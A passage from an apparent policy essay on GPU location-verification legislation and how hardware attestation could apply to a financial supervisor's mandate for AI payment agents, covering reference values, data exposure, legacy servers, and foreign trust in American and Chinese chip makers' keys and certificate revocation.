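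A location check only requires the GPU to answer a nonce, and a failed check wouldn't stop the GPU from working. But the owner can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else, because Nvidia doesn't publish full details of how the firmware works. Foster told MIT Technology Review of plans for a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that a tracking requirement would lead to remote control, even if today's chips have no hidden functions.

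Publishing the location check's code and letting outsiders confirm that the chip runs that version would reduce some of this suspicion, but it would not satisfy a government that believed the hardware itself was compromised.

### Reference values and data in a financial mandate

A financial supervisor that required attestation for every AI agent that can make payments would face several of the questions Congress has considered, starting with what each machine should be compared with. For an exported chip, the equivalent of a reference value is its approved location, which rarely changes, whereas a bank's agent needs new reference values with every update.

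If 50 banks each ran four agents and updated them weekly, a supervisor that approved every version would have to review 10,400 a year. It could not review that many well, but letting the banks choose their own reference values would mean trusting them without a check. As a workable compromise, banks could deposit their reference values and test results with the supervisor before using a new version. The supervisor could then examine a random sample and any version involved in a disputed payment. Deposited values would also prevent a bank from deciding after a loss which version it had approved.

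CSET's suggestion of a trial period with a choice of methods would also suit finance, but only if the supervisor asked every bank for the same minimum evidence. Otherwise, one bank might submit TPM quotes and another a letter from its chief technology officer, and the supervisor could not compare them.

A mandate would also have to limit who sees the data. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) discusses what the Fleet Intelligence service collects and what cloud customers should clarify. Banks would have particular reason to ask, because readings of GPU activity could show when their trading models were busy, which a competitor might find useful even without seeing any trades. A supervisor needs the quote, the event log and the reference values to verify an agent's software, but not a continuous record of power use.

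The third party that CSET proposes could run a verifier for banks and report only the results. It would need rules on how long it could keep the evidence and whether it could give it to another government agency. A verifier run by the chip maker would be simpler to set up, but the maker would learn about its customers' business.

### Servers already in use

The duty in the March version applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. It would apparently not cover a chip already installed in Malaysia that stays with the same owner. This spares owners from replacing equipment, but exempts many of the chips that smugglers might want to buy.

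A financial rule that covered only new servers would have the same gap. If a bank replaced a fifth of its servers each year, the rule would take five years to cover them all, and in the meantime the bank could keep its payment agent on an old one. A better rule would apply to the activity, for instance by requiring attestation for any agent that can pay more than £10,000 without human approval. The bank could then move that agent to a suitable server without replacing the others.

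The March version also limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. A financial mandate with the same limit could start with TPM quotes, which many existing servers can produce, but it couldn't require a guarantee processor that nobody has built. For machines that can't attest, the supervisor could allow unannounced inspections as a temporary substitute. A small bank might prefer them, since an inspector can look at one server in an afternoon.

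### Foreign trust in American keys

A supervisor in Jakarta can check the signature on an Nvidia report as easily as one in Washington can, but also has to trust that Nvidia issued certificates only to genuine chips and that no government had ordered it to make an exception. The same applies to Intel's and AMD's quotes. Even with proof of who owns the data centre, the supervisor still relies on the American company to vouch for the chip, because the local owner vouches for custody of the machine.

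Revocation could worry foreign banks even more. Suppose a supervisor required a valid quote for every large payment, and the United States then ordered a chip maker to revoke the certificates of a sanctioned bank's servers. The chips would keep working, but the verifier would reject their quotes and the bank's large payments would stop. A rule meant to provide evidence would have let another country block payments. The supervisor could reduce this risk by keeping its own record of valid certificates and reviewing each revocation before acting on it, but it might then respond too slowly to a real theft of keys.

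American banks would face the same problem in reverse if a Chinese bank's agent ran on Huawei chips. To avoid this, each supervisor could verify the machines in its own country and send foreign banks only a signed verdict. A bank in London would then rely on the Indonesian supervisor instead of the chip maker. This could work between countries that already trust each other's supervision, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's verdicts while they argue over backdoors.

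Some countries may need to handle both sets of keys. Techkoll reported in December 2026 that Malaysia was building two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. A Malaysian bank that used both might have to satisfy verifiers that each rejected half of its evidence. For payments between a bank using American chips and one using Chinese chips, records signed by both banks would be easier to agree on, because each bank can check the other's signature without trusting its chips.
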